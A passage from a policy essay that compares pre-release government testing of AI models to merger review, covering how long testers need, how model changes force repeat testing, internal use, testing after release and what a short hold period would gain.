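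If a release needed the institute's express approval, testers could keep testing after the deadline, and the delay would be visible. The developer would still have a reason to start talks early, because it would want approval sooner. Early talks therefore don't depend entirely on the testers' fear of missing the deadline.

The first condition is the most doubtful, because testing time isn't fixed and people tend to fit their work to the time they have. The British target probably shortened merger talks, for example. A 30-day limit might likewise lead testers to do 70 days' work in 45.

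But officials would need enough staff. In July 2025, the experts who led work on the safety part of the AI Office's Code urged the Commission to expand the Office's safety unit to 100 people, and said its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. They had drafted the Code assuming it would cover 5 to 15 companies, while some estimates put hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years. If each of those models had a 30-day review, officials would have a strong reason to keep files from becoming "complete" too quickly.

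### A model that changes during the talks

The comparison with mergers depends on early work remaining useful. A merger usually stays much the same between the first draft and the filing, but a developer may keep training its model throughout the talks or, as with GPT-6.2 Astra, strengthen the safeguards after testers have seen the model. If early tests go out of date this quickly, they would seem to be of little use.

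In the invented example, suppose the testers work for *E* days before the clock starts and later have to repeat a share *r* of that work on the final version. In the 30 official days, they must complete the other 70 − *E* days of work and spend *rE* days on repeats. This is possible only if 70 − *E* + *rE* is no more than 30, so *E* must be at least 40 / (1 − *r*).

| Share of early work repeated | Early testing needed | Total time to release |
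|---|---|---|
| None | 40 days | 70 days |
| 25% | about 53 days | about 83 days |
| 40% | about 67 days | about 97 days |
| 50% | No amount is enough | – |

Changes to the model therefore lengthen the informal stage, up to a point. If testers must repeat more than about 43% of the work, starting early can't solve the problem, because the repeats alone would take more than 30 days even if they had finished all 70 days of work in advance.

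How much early testing work can be reused on the final version probably depends on the kind of test. A team might take weeks to build an automated test of hacking skills and then rerun it on a new version in a day or two. Attacks on safeguards are harder to reuse, because the developer may have changed the safeguards to stop them. I expect early talks to be most useful for measuring what a model can do, and least useful for checking whether its final safeguards work.

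If a developer deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier reasons for calling the risks acceptable, the Code requires it to complete a new assessment and update the Model Report before offering the changed version. The developer still doesn't have to wait for the Commission to respond.

### Internal use

While officials review a merger, the standstill obligation prevents most of the harm they are worried about. A hold on AI releases would prevent less, because a developer can use its model internally as soon as it works. The Senate bill would allow this because it defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company could have thousands of copies writing code for its own engineers while the Department of Energy was still testing the model.

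Some of the danger may come at this stage, as the accident in AISI's laboratory showed. A longer waiting period would do nothing to prevent such harm, and might leave a powerful model in internal use for longer before outsiders knew about it.

Internal use could also make a developer more patient in early talks than a merging company would be. A developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one, whereas a buyer gets almost nothing from a merger until it closes. But the developer also loses sales while it waits and gives its rivals time to catch up, so it isn't clear which effect is stronger.

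A government could extend the rules to internal use. The AI Office's Code already covers a developer's development, internal use and release of a model, although the developer still decides whether to proceed. If a hold applied to internal use, the waiting period would begin much earlier, probably before the model was finished, so testers would have even more to repeat later.

### Testing after release

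The best reason to think that AI review won't follow the merger pattern is that testing can continue after a release. Two companies are very hard to separate once they have combined their factories and staff, so merger officials want their answers before that happens. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it or switch it off within hours. In the example, testers who ran out of time on day 30 could finish on day 70 with the model already on sale, and the developer could fix what they found.

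The Code supports this kind of testing. Unless a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, developers must give a suitable number of independent testers free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally can't delay publication of the testers' findings by more than 30 business days. With that access guaranteed, testers have less reason to try to fit all their work in before release, and so less reason to delay the start of the waiting period.

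This works only if the developer can take the model back. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them whatever the developer or the Commission decides later. Some damage also happens too quickly for a later fix to prevent, for instance if an attacker finds a serious flaw on day 31. A law could reasonably set a longer waiting period for downloadable models than for models that run only on the developer's computers.

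Long reviews would also conflict with developers' frequent model releases. If a 70-day test of GPT-6 Astra had started on 3 September 2026, the day its rollout began, it would have ended on 12 November, about when OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale. A developer in that position would push hard for testers to work alongside its engineers during training, and much of that work would happen before any official review period began.

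### What a short hold would still gain

A hold period could be worthwhile even if much of the review happened before it. Testers currently have no guaranteed time, as Apollo's three days with Astra showed. In the example, they get at least 30 days, and 70 if they decide when the clock starts. However, the public loses an accurate record of how long the review took. Lawmakers could correct this by requiring the institute to publish, on release day, the date it first had access to any version.

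Lawmakers might also give testers a short deadline to accept or reject a file, as some lawyers wanted the CMA to do for merger drafts. This would stop testers from delaying that decision, but it wouldn't give them more time to test. If they had to accept a complete file within five days, the developer could release its model on day 35, when testing was only halfway through. Testers would also need a longer legal period, and the 90 days in the earlier draft of Trump's order would have been enough.
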